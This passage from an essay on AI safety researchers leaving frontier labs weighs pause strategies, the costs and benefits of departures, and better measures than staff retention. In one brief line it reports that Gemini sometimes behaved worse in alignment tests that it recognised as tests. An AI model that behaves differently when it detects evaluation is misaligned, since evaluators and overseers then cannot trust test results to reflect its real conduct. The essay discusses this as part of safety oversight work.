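If strong teams improved the odds by only one percentage point instead of ten, quitting would be justified if it raised the chance of a pause to about 13%. So two people who agree about politics can still disagree about quitting if they disagree about how much safety teams achieve.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that a large share of the good outcomes would come from the fallback, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that the world should prepare for both a pause and the fallback, but doubts that every person or group should. He thinks one more person leaving may not have the same effect as everybody leaving at once, and that moderate efforts to get people to stop would probably help even the fallback plan. The public attention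 gained from a single resignation may outweigh a small loss to the team.

Geoffrey Irving, who left DeepMind for a government institute, objected that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its rivals don't follow. This plan would need many of the researchers whom Bengio wants to resign.

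Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the fallback on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he asks what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. Staff at each leading company could believe that their company was the responsible one and so should stay ahead, and together they would produce the race they all fear. His objection applies most directly to people who make models more capable. It applies to safety researchers only to the extent that their work speeds the company up, which is also one of Bengio's complaints.

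### What departures cost and what they spread

When a researcher leaves, the company loses knowledge that may exist nowhere else. When OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak in October 2026, it presumably kept his files on the Hugging Face break-in, but it lost someone who had worked on its own investigation, dealt with METR's, and could explain to an outsider how the findings related to each other.

Departures can also end a project. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after its leaders resigned, ten months into a four-year programme and with its weak-to-strong research still at an early stage.

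Other departures led to organisations that the companies could not easily have created themselves. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and started the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later separated. By 2026 METR was investigating an incident at OpenAI and recruiting safety researchers from DeepMind and Anthropic. It is valuable largely because it is outside the companies it examines. Anthropic is a more doubtful example, because its founders gave safety researchers another place to work but also added a strong competitor to the race that Bengio wants to slow.

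Leaving can also make a warning more credible, as Coxon's resignation did in September 2026. He had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and was not a safety researcher. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that dozens of politicians called for new AI safety rules after the news broke. Others had resigned with similar warnings before. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) says the difference this time was that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the concern. Coxon's exit therefore prompted his former colleagues to speak up, whereas Hirschman's example would suggest that the remaining staff should have become quieter. But politicians call for rules much more readily than they pass them, so the attention may have had little practical effect.

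Finally, people who leave take their methods with them. At OpenAI in 2018, Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems. Irving then led work on debate at DeepMind, and that work continued after he left. His move from OpenAI counts as a loss in a retention table, but it spread the research programme to a second laboratory.

Whether a departure does more harm than good varies across these examples. It does the most harm when the person leaves unfinished work that nobody else understands, and the most good when they can use the same knowledge somewhere with more freedom. Neither effect depends much on how many people have already left.

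### What to measure instead

Retention measures how well an employer keeps its staff, not how safe its models are. A company could raise retention by making shares vest more slowly, without changing its models at all. A company can also retain its safety staff while its models have faults. ASAT still had experienced leaders when it found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse in alignment tests that it recognised as tests. The team's experience may well have helped it find this problem, which is a separate achievement from fixing it.

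Shah's case for patience would be easier to judge if companies published how many safety changes their teams proposed, how many reached the final product, and how long that took. Publishing how much computing power safety teams requested and received would help settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's 20% computing pledge. A record of how often safety objections changed a contract or stopped a launch would help in assessing Turner's doubts. A team can improve such figures by proposing only easy changes, so someone independent would need to judge which proposals mattered.

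Judging the models themselves requires more direct measures than staff retention. Benton wants companies to disclose how quickly capabilities are improving and how close they are to recursive self-improvement, and to report safety incidents and near-misses under stricter rules. He also wants minimum standards for companies' safety plans, with independent assessors checking whether the companies meet them. The checks matter because a low incident count may mean either that a company's models behave well or that the company is poor at noticing when they don't.
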